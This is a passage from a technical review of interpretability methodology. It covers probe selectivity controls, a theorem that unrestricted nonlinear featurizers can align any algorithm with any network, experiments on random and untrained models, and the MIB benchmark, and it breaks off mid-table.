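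This seems to conflict with *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), which argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent controls. That argument is about estimating mutual information, and it doesn't guarantee that the two controls give the same ranking of methods by accuracy.

Selectivity can also be hard to interpret when word identity is the wrong shortcut to test. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia language models at 19 points in training. Selectivity for the length of a word's dependency link and for its depth in the tree rose during training but was negative at every point. Both properties depend mostly on the sentence, so a fixed label for each word was easier to read out than either property.

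They found the opposite distortion for word-frequency statistics, which they scored with R², the share of variance a probe explains. No test word or sequence had appeared in training, so memorized labels were useless and the control R² was below zero. Selectivity was therefore higher than the probe's score on the real task.

### Controls for language-model hidden states

A useful control must include the shortcut that is actually available to the probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built one for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the activation vector from each step of the written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise.

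They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks, and tested them on questions held out from training. A probe could cheat here by using position, because vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls:

- The *origin control* gives every position in the reasoning one fixed random label. A probe can solve it only by working out which position a vector came from.
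- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but nothing else about a vector predicts its label.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
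| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. Selectivity against the within-position control averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 probes. It was only 0.042 for Qwen's probe on causal judgement, whose AUROC of 0.524 was barely above chance.

The shuffling also breaks the link between labels and questions, so a probe that only detected easy questions would still look selective. Comparing recovering and failed vectors from the same question would test for this.

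Shuffling labels without keeping them consistent for each word is a much weaker control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes on 13 models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task with real labels, and 0.332 on average with shuffled ones. But even a huge probe would fall to chance on new examples, because nothing it memorized would apply to them. The drop helps rule out errors in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into training, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang's control measures capacity because the same words appear in the test set with the same random labels.

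### Rules the probe can learn

The random-label control measures how much a probe can memorize. However, the danger with a nonlinear featurizer is often that it computes a simple rule itself, and the control can miss this entirely.

In hierarchical equality, one layer only copies the four objects forward. If there are 100 possible objects, a control task could give each of the 10,000 possible left pairs its own random truth value. A modest multilayer probe may learn to compare two objects, which takes a single rule, and still be far too small to store 10,000 arbitrary answers. Its selectivity would then be high even though the probe, not the layer, compared the objects.

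A baseline on the input helps more here. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes one that predicts the labels from short strings of characters in the text, without using the language model. In hierarchical equality, one could train the same probe on the raw objects. If the probe finds the match as easily in the raw objects as in the layer, its success on the layer is not evidence that the layer computed the match.

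### Readable but unused

Even if the layer did compute the variable, selectivity can't show that the network uses it. A linear probe can be perfectly accurate and highly selective on a coordinate that later layers never use. Testing whether the network uses the variable takes an intervention, such as deleting the direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

Mehrafarin and Konstas provide a real example of how far reading and steering can come apart. Their probes could tell recovering from failed vectors across different questions in a task. They also rotated the model's state towards a direction computed from each question's own recovering and failed vectors, which raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. The average of these directions over a task left accuracy at 46%. (That average isn't the probe's own direction, so this doesn't directly test what the probe reads.)

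Conversely, low selectivity is no evidence that activations have no effect on the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a task about object colours on which multilayer probes for six models looked successful until control probes did as well or better. For one Llama model, the correct answer was among the real probe's top ten guesses 82% of the time, against 88% for the control. Yet adding a *function vector*, which gets a model to carry out a particular task, could steer most of the models on the colour task.

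## A proof that any algorithm can be found in any network

Interventions can test what probes can't, but they prove little if the featurizer is allowed to be any invertible map, as Theorem 1 in the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues shows. For any algorithm and network that meet the theorem's five assumptions, some featurizer makes every interchange intervention give the output that the algorithm predicts.

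The featurizer in the theorem has one invertible map per layer, and each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinate in some layer. An intervention may only set a coordinate to a value that the coordinate takes on some input, possibly after other interventions in earlier layers. Researchers usually test this version of causal abstraction.

The theorem assumes the following:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
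2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations. A map with this property is called *injective*.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector from which the network gives that answer, with a strictly higher probability than any other answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for the algorithm. A variable that depends on another one can go in a later layer, and every layer has at least one coordinate left over.
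5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

### An AND that the network never computes

Consider a network that computes *exclusive or* (XOR) on two bits, x1 and x2. It outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Its hidden layer copies the input, so h = (x1, x2). The later layers compute |h1 − h2| and output 1 if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose someone proposes a different algorithm that first computes v = x1 AND x2 and then outputs (x1 OR x2) AND NOT v. The algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, but the network never computes x1 AND x2.

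A featurizer φ can have v as its first coordinate and a label for the input as its second. The four inputs produce four combinations of v and label. Swapping in v from another input can produce four more, such as v = 1 with the label 10. No input has that combination, so the network's normal activations don't determine where φ⁻¹ maps it. We can map it to any unused activation vector from which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

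| v | Label | Which inputs produce it | φ⁻¹ gives h = | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 01 | 01 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 00 | None | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 01 | None | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | None | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 11 | None | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |

For example, let the base be 11 and the source 10. The algorithm keeps x1 = x2 = 1 from the base and takes v = 0 from the source, so it outputs 1. In the network, the swap gives v = 0 with the label 11. The inverse map turns this into (3, 0), and the network outputs 1 because 3 is above 0.5.

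Of the sixteen ordered pairs of base and source, ten lead to one of the first four rows, where the network gives its usual answer. The other six lead to the last four rows, where we chose the activations to get the answer we wanted. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 1.

By contrast, an algorithm that sets v = x1 and then outputs v XOR x2 describes the network well, because h1 holds x1. It passes with the raw coordinates, and every swap produces activations that a real input also produces. But its IIA is also 1, so IIA doesn't distinguish the two algorithms if any featurizer is allowed.

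Requiring φ to be smooth wouldn't help. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can take any finite list of distinct points to any other list of the same length, including the eight in the table.

### Building the map layer by layer

The general proof does the same for infinitely many inputs and for any number of variables. It starts at the input and constructs φ one layer at a time. If the algorithm has no variables in a layer, φ leaves that layer's activations as they are. Otherwise the construction goes like this:

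1. Collect all the activation vectors that can reach this layer, including those that result from interventions in earlier layers. There are only countably many.
2. Send each one to a new vector, in such a way that no two of the new vectors share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers.
3. List the combinations that swaps can produce by mixing coordinates from different vectors. There are countably many of these too.
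4. For each combination that φ hasn't already produced, work out the algorithm's answer. Then pick an unused activation vector from which the network gives that answer, and let φ⁻¹ send the combination there.
5. Define φ on all the remaining vectors so that it is invertible everywhere.

After step 2, each coordinate on its own identifies the whole activation vector. Since no layer loses information, it also identifies the input and the effects of any earlier interventions. A variable's coordinate therefore determines its value, whether or not the network computes that variable. In step 4, the swapped coordinates determine the new values of their variables, and the leftover coordinate identifies the base. Together these determine the algorithm's answer.

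Step 4 never runs out of activation vectors. If an answer is strictly the most likely one at some h, it is also the most likely one everywhere in a small ball around h, because the network is continuous. The ball contains uncountably many vectors, and the construction has used only countably many.

The network then passes the chosen vectors on to the next layer, where they are still distinct. The leftover coordinates in that layer preserve the values of all the earlier variables, so the construction can continue. Once the construction has covered every layer, the network's output matches the algorithm's after every allowed intervention.

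The XOR featurizer's first coordinate holds only v, which is less information than the general construction stores in a coordinate. In that construction, a coordinate labelled "x1 AND x2" would have a different value for each of the four inputs, so swapping it between two different inputs would always give a combination that no input produces.

The proof also relies little on the fifth assumption, because the network's answers on real inputs matter only when base and source are the same. In all other cases, the featurizer determines the activations. This makes it less surprising that, in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, flexible featurizers could find an algorithm even in networks that fail the task.

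### Why a linear map lacks this freedom

With a linear featurizer, an interchange intervention always has the form

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P is a matrix that picks out the part of the difference belonging to the swapped coordinates. The researcher can choose P, but the same P then applies to every pair. There is no way to decide separately where each new combination should go.

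Suppose we swap the same coordinates twice, once with input a as the base and b as the source, and once with the roles reversed. Together, the two swaps only exchange values between the original vectors, so the two results add up to the sum of those vectors.

This is enough to rule out the AND algorithm. Take the inputs 00 and 11, whose activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two swapped vectors must add up to (1, 1), so if h1 − h2 is t for one of them, it is −t for the other. The network's output depends only on |h1 − h2|, so it is the same for both swaps. But the algorithm predicts 0 when the base is 00 and 1 when the base is 11. Every linear map, including every rotation, therefore gets at least one of these two swaps wrong.

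Linear maps can still produce activations that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, some combinations will fall outside almost any shape other than a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

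Leaving the data distribution in this way is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), it is hard to check which has happened, because in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

So a rotation can't move activations to arbitrary positions, but it can still pass the test with a spurious feature. The 2026 proof of this by Sutter and colleagues requires fairly strict conditions on the geometry of the activations, including directions that happen to suit the spurious feature, which an unrestricted map doesn't need.

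### How realistic the assumptions are

**Countable inputs.** This assumption holds for text, because finite token strings are countable, and for digital images of a fixed size. It fails for Sutter and colleagues' version of the hierarchical equality task, where each object is a vector of four real numbers. The failure hardly matters in practice, because a computer can represent only finitely many distinct numbers.

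**No loss of information.** Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is injective with probability 1 when its weights are still random, meaning that it sends different inputs to different outputs. Without that proof, this would look like the least plausible assumption, because many parts of a network can send different inputs to the same output. For example, some units replace every negative number with zero.

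The core of the proof is that a layer can give two different vectors the same output only if some weight equals one exact number, which depends on the other weights and the two vectors. If the weight comes from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of vectors to consider, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

This theorem applies only before training, and only to the activations at all token positions taken together. Sutter and colleagues conjectured that it also holds for a single position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved this for the last token's activations and showed that it still holds after training.

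They treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. If the network's components are smooth enough (strictly, *real-analytic*), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, so the function can't be zero for all weights. They also show that any finite number of gradient descent steps has zero probability of moving the weights into such a set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same activations.

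Both proofs assume that activations are exact real numbers, which can matter for long prompts. An activation vector in the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates, so it holds at most 12,288 bits if each coordinate is a 16-bit number. Specifying a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits, so some of these prompts must share a vector. This problem does not arise for the short prompts that interpretability experiments typically use.

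These results also fall slightly short of what the construction needs. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the later layers must also keep the unused vectors from step 4 distinct. The theorems don't cover those vectors, because they depend on the weights. If all the variables are in one layer, the problem doesn't arise.

The proof assumes that the model can produce every possible answer. A language model's last layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so some tokens may never be the most likely one. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice, and for a given test the model only has to be able to produce the answers that the task allows.

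*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) supports the argument for earlier layers. In GPT-style models, each component computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales its input to a bounded length. The component therefore moves every vector by at most some fixed distance, and a continuous map that does this must reach every point in the space. So if some vector at the last layer gives a certain answer, some set of activations at each earlier layer leads to that vector.

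This argument allows changes at every token position, so it doesn't guarantee that a featurizer limited to one position can produce every answer.

Jiang and Haghtalab also show that two-layer networks without this design often fail to reach every output vector. That doesn't contradict the assumption, which only requires the network to give each answer somewhere. For example, the XOR network needs only one region where it outputs 0 and another where it outputs 1.

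An algorithm with three successive steps needs three layers, and each layer needs one coordinate per variable plus one more. Large language models are deep and wide enough for any algorithm a researcher is likely to propose.

**A network that solves the task.** No real network is right on every input. When the network gets an input wrong, a swap that uses that input as both base and source also gives the wrong answer, so IIA can't be perfect on a set that includes that pair. The construction still works for pairs of different inputs.

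The assumptions hold closely enough for the theorem to be relevant to real language models. The more serious question is whether anyone would ever train such a featurizer.

### Why the map may be hard to learn

The theorem shows only that the featurizer exists. Constructing it would require knowing the activations for every input and the network's output from every relevant activation vector. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

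In the XOR example, suppose the training pairs never combine the base 11 with a different source input. Then training never uses v = 0 with the label 11. The other seven rows of the table don't determine where φ⁻¹ should send this combination, so a featurizer that fits them perfectly could still fail on it. With infinitely many inputs, the construction requires infinitely many such separate choices, and no finite training set can cover them all.

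Even when a layer preserves all the information about the input, some of it may be very hard to extract. Sutter and colleagues checked this in a small network trained on hierarchical equality. They compared 1,280,000 inputs with a random subset of 10,000 and recorded the smallest distance between any two. This was 0.085 for the inputs but only about 0.0003 for their activations at the third layer. Among pairs with different correct answers, the smallest distance at that layer was still 0.089. The network kept the inputs distinct but mapped many of those with the same answer very close together. To tell these inputs apart, a featurizer must greatly magnify the differences between their activations.

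A practical featurizer is also a neural network of limited size, trained by gradient descent, so it tends to learn patterns that apply to many inputs. Testing on new inputs is useful because a featurizer that has only memorized where to send each combination should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. One of Sutter and colleagues' featurizers did fail when the test sentences contained new names.

However, passing such a test is weaker evidence, because a featurizer that has learned a general rule, such as how to compare two objects, passes even if the network never applies that rule.

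### The dilemma

The theorem is the basis for the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear featurizers can miss variables. But if researchers allow any featurizer, every algorithm that solves the task passes, so passing is not evidence for any of them.

A compromise, such as using a small nonlinear network as the featurizer, involves the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity as probing. Sutter and colleagues point out that probing researchers never agreed on a solution, and the theory of causal abstraction doesn't provide one either.

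Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without an assumption about encoding. They recommend choosing maps case by case, using linear ones when researchers have reason to expect a linear encoding of the variable. Otherwise, researchers may have to accept some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Under the theorem, some nonlinear featurizers can still be correct, and some restrictions can be less arbitrary than others. In the XOR example, allowing only linear maps correctly rules out the algorithm that uses AND and keeps the one that uses x1. A restricted family of featurizers can provide evidence as long as false algorithms fail under it. How many fail depends on the network and the task, so researchers have to test this experimentally.

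Philosophers similarly debate when a physical system counts as carrying out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the two debates by examining which operations on a system should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

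## Finding the algorithm in networks that cannot run it

A network with random weights is a useful test case because we know it doesn't run any algorithm that solves the task. If a featurizer finds an algorithm there, the featurizer must have supplied that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues ran experiments of this kind to see whether ordinary training can find such featurizers and how complex they have to be.

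### Three families of maps

The simplest featurizer the researchers tried is the *identity map*, which leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to occupy individual neurons. They chose these neurons greedily, repeatedly giving each variable the neuron that lowered the loss most.

The *linear map* is an orthogonal matrix, as in the original version of distributed alignment search (DAS).

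The *nonlinear map* is a *reversible residual network*, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the coordinates into two halves, a and b, and updates them in turn:

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G are small neural networks. They don't need to be invertible, because subtraction undoes each step: b = b′ − G(a′), then a = a′ − F(b). Adding layers or giving F and G more hidden units makes the map more flexible.

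A few such additions can compute a variable that the network never computes. Suppose a layer copies two input bits and has a spare coordinate that is always 0, so h = (x1, x2, 0). For brevity, let each step change any one coordinate using the other two.

1. Add 1 to the third coordinate if the first two are equal. This gives (x1, x2, m), where m is 1 if the bits match and 0 if they don't.
2. Work out x1 from x2 and m, and subtract it from the first coordinate. This gives (0, x2, m).

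The truth value "the bits match" now has its own coordinate, m. The base input 11 becomes (0, 1, 1), and the source input 10 becomes (0, 0, 0). Swapping in the source's m changes the base's vector to (0, 1, 0). Undoing the two steps gives h = (0, 1, 0), which is the layer's normal activation vector for the input 01. The rest of the network therefore responds as it would to any input whose bits don't match. The swap works perfectly, even though the layer only copies its input.

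### Hierarchical equality

In Sutter and colleagues' version of this task, each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has three hidden layers of 16 units, and after training it is right more than 99% of the time. They tested the three algorithms introduced earlier. One computes both truth values, another computes only the left truth value, and the third just copies the first object forward.

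For each algorithm, they trained featurizers on 1,280,000 interventions and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 10,000 new ones. The task has two possible answers, so guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, both algorithms that use truth values scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. But with a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the low scores with linear maps don't show that the network no longer uses those truth values by the third layer.

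This has two possible explanations. The third layer may still hold the truth values in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the RevNet may compute them from whatever the layer does hold. The information is still there, since inputs that differ in at least one of the two truth values were at least about 0.015 apart at the third layer, roughly 45 times the smallest distance overall. That makes the first explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the second, and IIA can't distinguish them.

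IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. By the theorem, unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any network, but the RevNet was probably too small to learn this alignment. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 interventions, it memorized them, with IIA above 99%. When they trained it on the full set of a million, IIA didn't get above 55% even on the training data. A low IIA therefore counts against an algorithm only if the featurizer was capable of aligning it with the network.

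They also trained featurizers on the network at different stages of its training. Before the network had been trained at all, the most complex RevNet reached more than 80% at the first layer for the algorithm with both truth values. Simpler featurizers caught up gradually as the network learned the task.

This is possible because even an untrained network outputs True for some activation vectors and False for others. As in the proof of the theorem, the featurizer can match each setting of the algorithm's variables to activation vectors that produce the algorithm's output.

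### Names in Pythia models

The second set of experiments used *indirect object identification*, a standard test for language models. A prompt names two people, and then one of them gives something away, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana".

The hypothesized algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. If A and B are the names in the order they first appear, the full sentence has either the pattern ABAB (A gives to B) or ABBA (B gives to A). The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

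Sutter and colleagues intervened on the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task.

| Model size | Learns the task? | RevNet's IIA before training | RevNet's IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M | No | Perfect | Reduced |
| 160M and 410M | Yes | Perfect | Perfect or nearly so |

The algorithm was thus easier to find in the small models before training than after it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations concentrate in a few directions, making it harder for the featurizer to extract the information it needs. If so, high IIA here depends more on how accessible the input is than on whether the model can do the task.

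They then followed the 410M model through training. It starts to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Featurizer | IIA during training of the 410M model |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training goes on |
| RevNet with 4 layers | Nearly perfect, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
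| RevNet with 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including before training |

The dip may come from an early stage in which the model mostly predicts common words and ignores the context. Changing the activations then has little effect on the answer.

The linear results look the most sensible, since their IIA rises when the model learns the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formalize this intuition. They also point out that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even these maps may be doing part of the task.

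The results don't depend on a single training run, but they varied across five more versions of the 410M model trained from different seeds. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but the researchers couldn't find an alignment even with a nonlinear map. They suspect that they didn't train that featurizer well enough. When they trained a featurizer on the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped, so a failed search is weak evidence that no map exists.

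The featurizers for untrained models also seem to store more than the variable they are supposed to isolate. Suppose the swapped block held only the pattern, ABAB or ABBA. If the base and source had the same pattern, the swap would change nothing, and the untrained model would give its usual answer, which is right about half the time. If half of all pairs were like this, IIA could be at most 75%. A perfect score means that the block also carries other information about the prompt. It had room for this because it took up half of the layer's dimensions.

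This warning sign disappears in a model that solves the task, because the model's usual answer is already right when the patterns agree. A block can then score 100% whether it holds only the pattern or much more.

### Testing on new names

In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410M model with no names shared between the two sets.

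For the untrained model, even complex maps no longer produced an alignment that worked on the test set. For the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear maps still scored reasonably high. The untrained model's featurizer had evidently relied on details of the particular names in the featurizer's training data.

Testing on new names rules out more shortcuts than testing on new sentences, but a featurizer that has learned a general rule can still pass. In the hierarchical equality task, the objects are random lists of numbers, so almost every test object is new, and the untrained network still scored above 80%. A general rule is probably harder to learn in an untrained Pythia model, where each name starts as an arbitrary vector and many random layers mix it with the rest of the sentence.

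Passing the test in the trained model still shows that training has given the activations some regularity that holds across names. That regularity could be the pattern itself or only an ingredient of it. For instance, the layer might record which name came first and which was repeated, without comparing the two. A RevNet could do the comparison itself and would pass with any names. A rotation can't make that comparison, so the linear map's result on new names is better evidence for the pattern.

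### Scrambling the task

Researchers can also keep the network and replace the task, instead of replacing the network with a random one. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) does this by adapting Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. Its benchmark has 29 tasks made of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

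Each method they tested picks out a single direction in activation space. The test gives the base sentence the source's value along that direction and measures

log [ p(yb)/p(ys) × p*(ys)/p*(yb) ]

Here yb is the right word for the base, ys is the right word for the source, and p and p* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. If "is" has probability 0.9 and "are" 0.1, and the swap reverses them, the score is log(9 × 9), or about 4.4. A swap with no effect scores 0.

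DAS had by far the largest effects. However, it trains its direction on the model's outputs and can make the model produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. Arora and colleagues therefore adjusted each method's score for how well it did on an arbitrary pairing. The adjusted score is a version of selectivity. The table compares DAS with a linear probe's direction and with the difference between the two classes' average activations.

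| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

In the largest model, DAS had almost three times the probe's effect on the output but only about two-thirds of its selectivity. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160M parameters. A large effect on the output is therefore poor evidence that DAS has found the direction the model uses for grammar. These results are for a single direction, and a RevNet has far more freedom to impose an arbitrary pairing.

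### Sparse features in random transformers

Random networks can also produce convincing results for methods that never look at the output. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomized versions:

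- the model as it was before training
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar version that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start

As a further control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

To score a feature, a language model first wrote a description of it from examples of text that activate it. The language model was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

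In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. So we can't conclude from a high average score that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

The features themselves were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased through the layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomized models it tended to stay low, so a typical feature responded to only one token or a few. A description such as "active on the word *cat*" is accurate and scores well, but the feature only repeats what was in the input.

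A single matrix illustrates one possible reason why random layers keep such features intact. If an activation vector is Dz, where the code z has only a few active features, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has different directions but the same code. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear layers might even make data look sparser, though they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

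Random networks don't do well on every measure. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess transformers, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the input the way rare words are.

### A significance test against random networks

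*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the large number of regions tested.

The proposal is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomized networks and compute

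p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. For IIA, each randomized network needs its own newly trained featurizer. If 20 untrained copies of a model all reached perfect IIA, as the untrained Pythia models did with RevNets, p would be 1 no matter how well the trained model scored.

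The paper applies the test to linear probes, with 100 randomized networks for each task.

| Task | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better than guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
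| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Far better than guessing, even at the embeddings | Significantly better by the final layers |

For the place names, the randomized networks kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and one after all the random layers explained about 38%. So most of what a probe finds in this model was already in the embeddings.

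Instead of randomizing all the weights, researchers can randomize a single block of layers, use a partly trained checkpoint or shuffle the labels. Each control tests something different. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the later layers, for example, tests what those layers add to the embeddings.

### What a high score on a random network means

A random network usually preserves its input, so a good probe should be able to read many properties from it. Those properties are present in the activations, and finding them in a random network doesn't make them any less present in a trained one. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that autoencoders may correctly describe the little that a random network does. The "Dead Salmons" paper therefore focuses on how much better probes do on the trained network than on the random one.

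For interchange interventions the objection has less force. A high IIA is supposed to be evidence of how the network gets its answers, and an untrained network doesn't get the right answers in any systematic way. Perfect IIA there is simply a false positive. But it doesn't follow that the same result for a trained network is false. What matters is the ratio

P(high IIA | the network uses the algorithm) / P(high IIA | it doesn't)

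If a deep RevNet gets a high IIA in both cases, the ratio is close to 1, and the result leaves us about as unsure as before.

Subtracting the random network's score doesn't solve this problem. If both networks score 100%, the difference is zero even if the trained one uses the algorithm. It is more useful to make the test harder, with a simpler map or new names, until the random network fails.

Even then, a random network is a weak baseline, and a trained network that solves the task in a different way is a stronger one. Sutter and colleagues built such networks for a task with three pairs of objects. The answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does. One algorithm computes "left and middle both match" and "middle and right both match", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "the middle pair matches" and "at least one outer pair matches",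 then checks whether both are true.

They trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to store the second algorithm's variables there. Then they searched that layer of each network for both algorithms.

| Variables the network was trained to store | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and middle; middle and right | The same | About 1 | Nearly 1 |
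| Left and middle; middle and right | The other one | About 0.75 | Nearly 1 |
| Middle; at least one outer | The same | About 1 | 1 |
| Middle; at least one outer | The other one | About 0.65 | 1 |

The linear map identifies the right algorithm in both networks, while with the RevNet either algorithm fits. The comparison favours linear maps, though, because training placed each variable in its own group of neurons. It does not test how well a rotation would do if the network stored its variables on a curve.

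Smaller RevNets may keep some ability to tell algorithms apart. In a network trained on the same task without being told what to store, a one-layer RevNet found the algorithm with two "and" variables almost perfectly, even when F and G had only four hidden units. At the second layer, it never found the other algorithm perfectly, however many hidden units F and G had. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may not use that other algorithm, but nobody knows which algorithm it learned.

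## A benchmark and a false carry digit

Nobody knows in advance which variables a large language model uses, so researchers compare featurizers for these models on shared tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. It has two tracks. One is about finding which parts of a model matter for a task. The other, the causal-variable track, tests whether a featurizer can isolate a named variable.

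The tasks include the name-completion sentences described earlier, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, and school science questions. They also include multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer in the prompt, and questions about cities, where the variables are a city's country, continent and language.

For each variable, a researcher uploads a trained featurizer, its inverse and a list of the coordinates that are claimed to hold the variable. The benchmark then runs interchange interventions on fixed pairs of base and source inputs and reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The addition task has 34,400 training prompts, 1,000 public test prompts and 1,000 private ones that researchers never see. In the name task, the private prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

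A featurizer that has learned a general rule can still pass a test on new numbers, as in the earlier tests on new names. The carry in addition follows such a rule, so a featurizer that computes the carry will do equally well on numbers it hasn't seen.

Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS) located variables best, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons.

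### The nonlinear entries

The 2025 contest at the BlackboxNLP workshop used this benchmark. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The first adds a small network:

u = GELU(W₁x)

x̂ = tanh(W₂u)

GELU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative numbers, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The second extension, called "orthogonal", keeps only the tanh step.

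The table gives the IIA scores (in per cent) that Arad and colleagues report. The first number is an average over layers and sets of source inputs, and the number in brackets is for the best layer. The "whole vector" column gives baseline scores from replacing the entire activation vector with the source's.

| Model and variable | Whole vector | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
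| Llama 3.1, continent of a city | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
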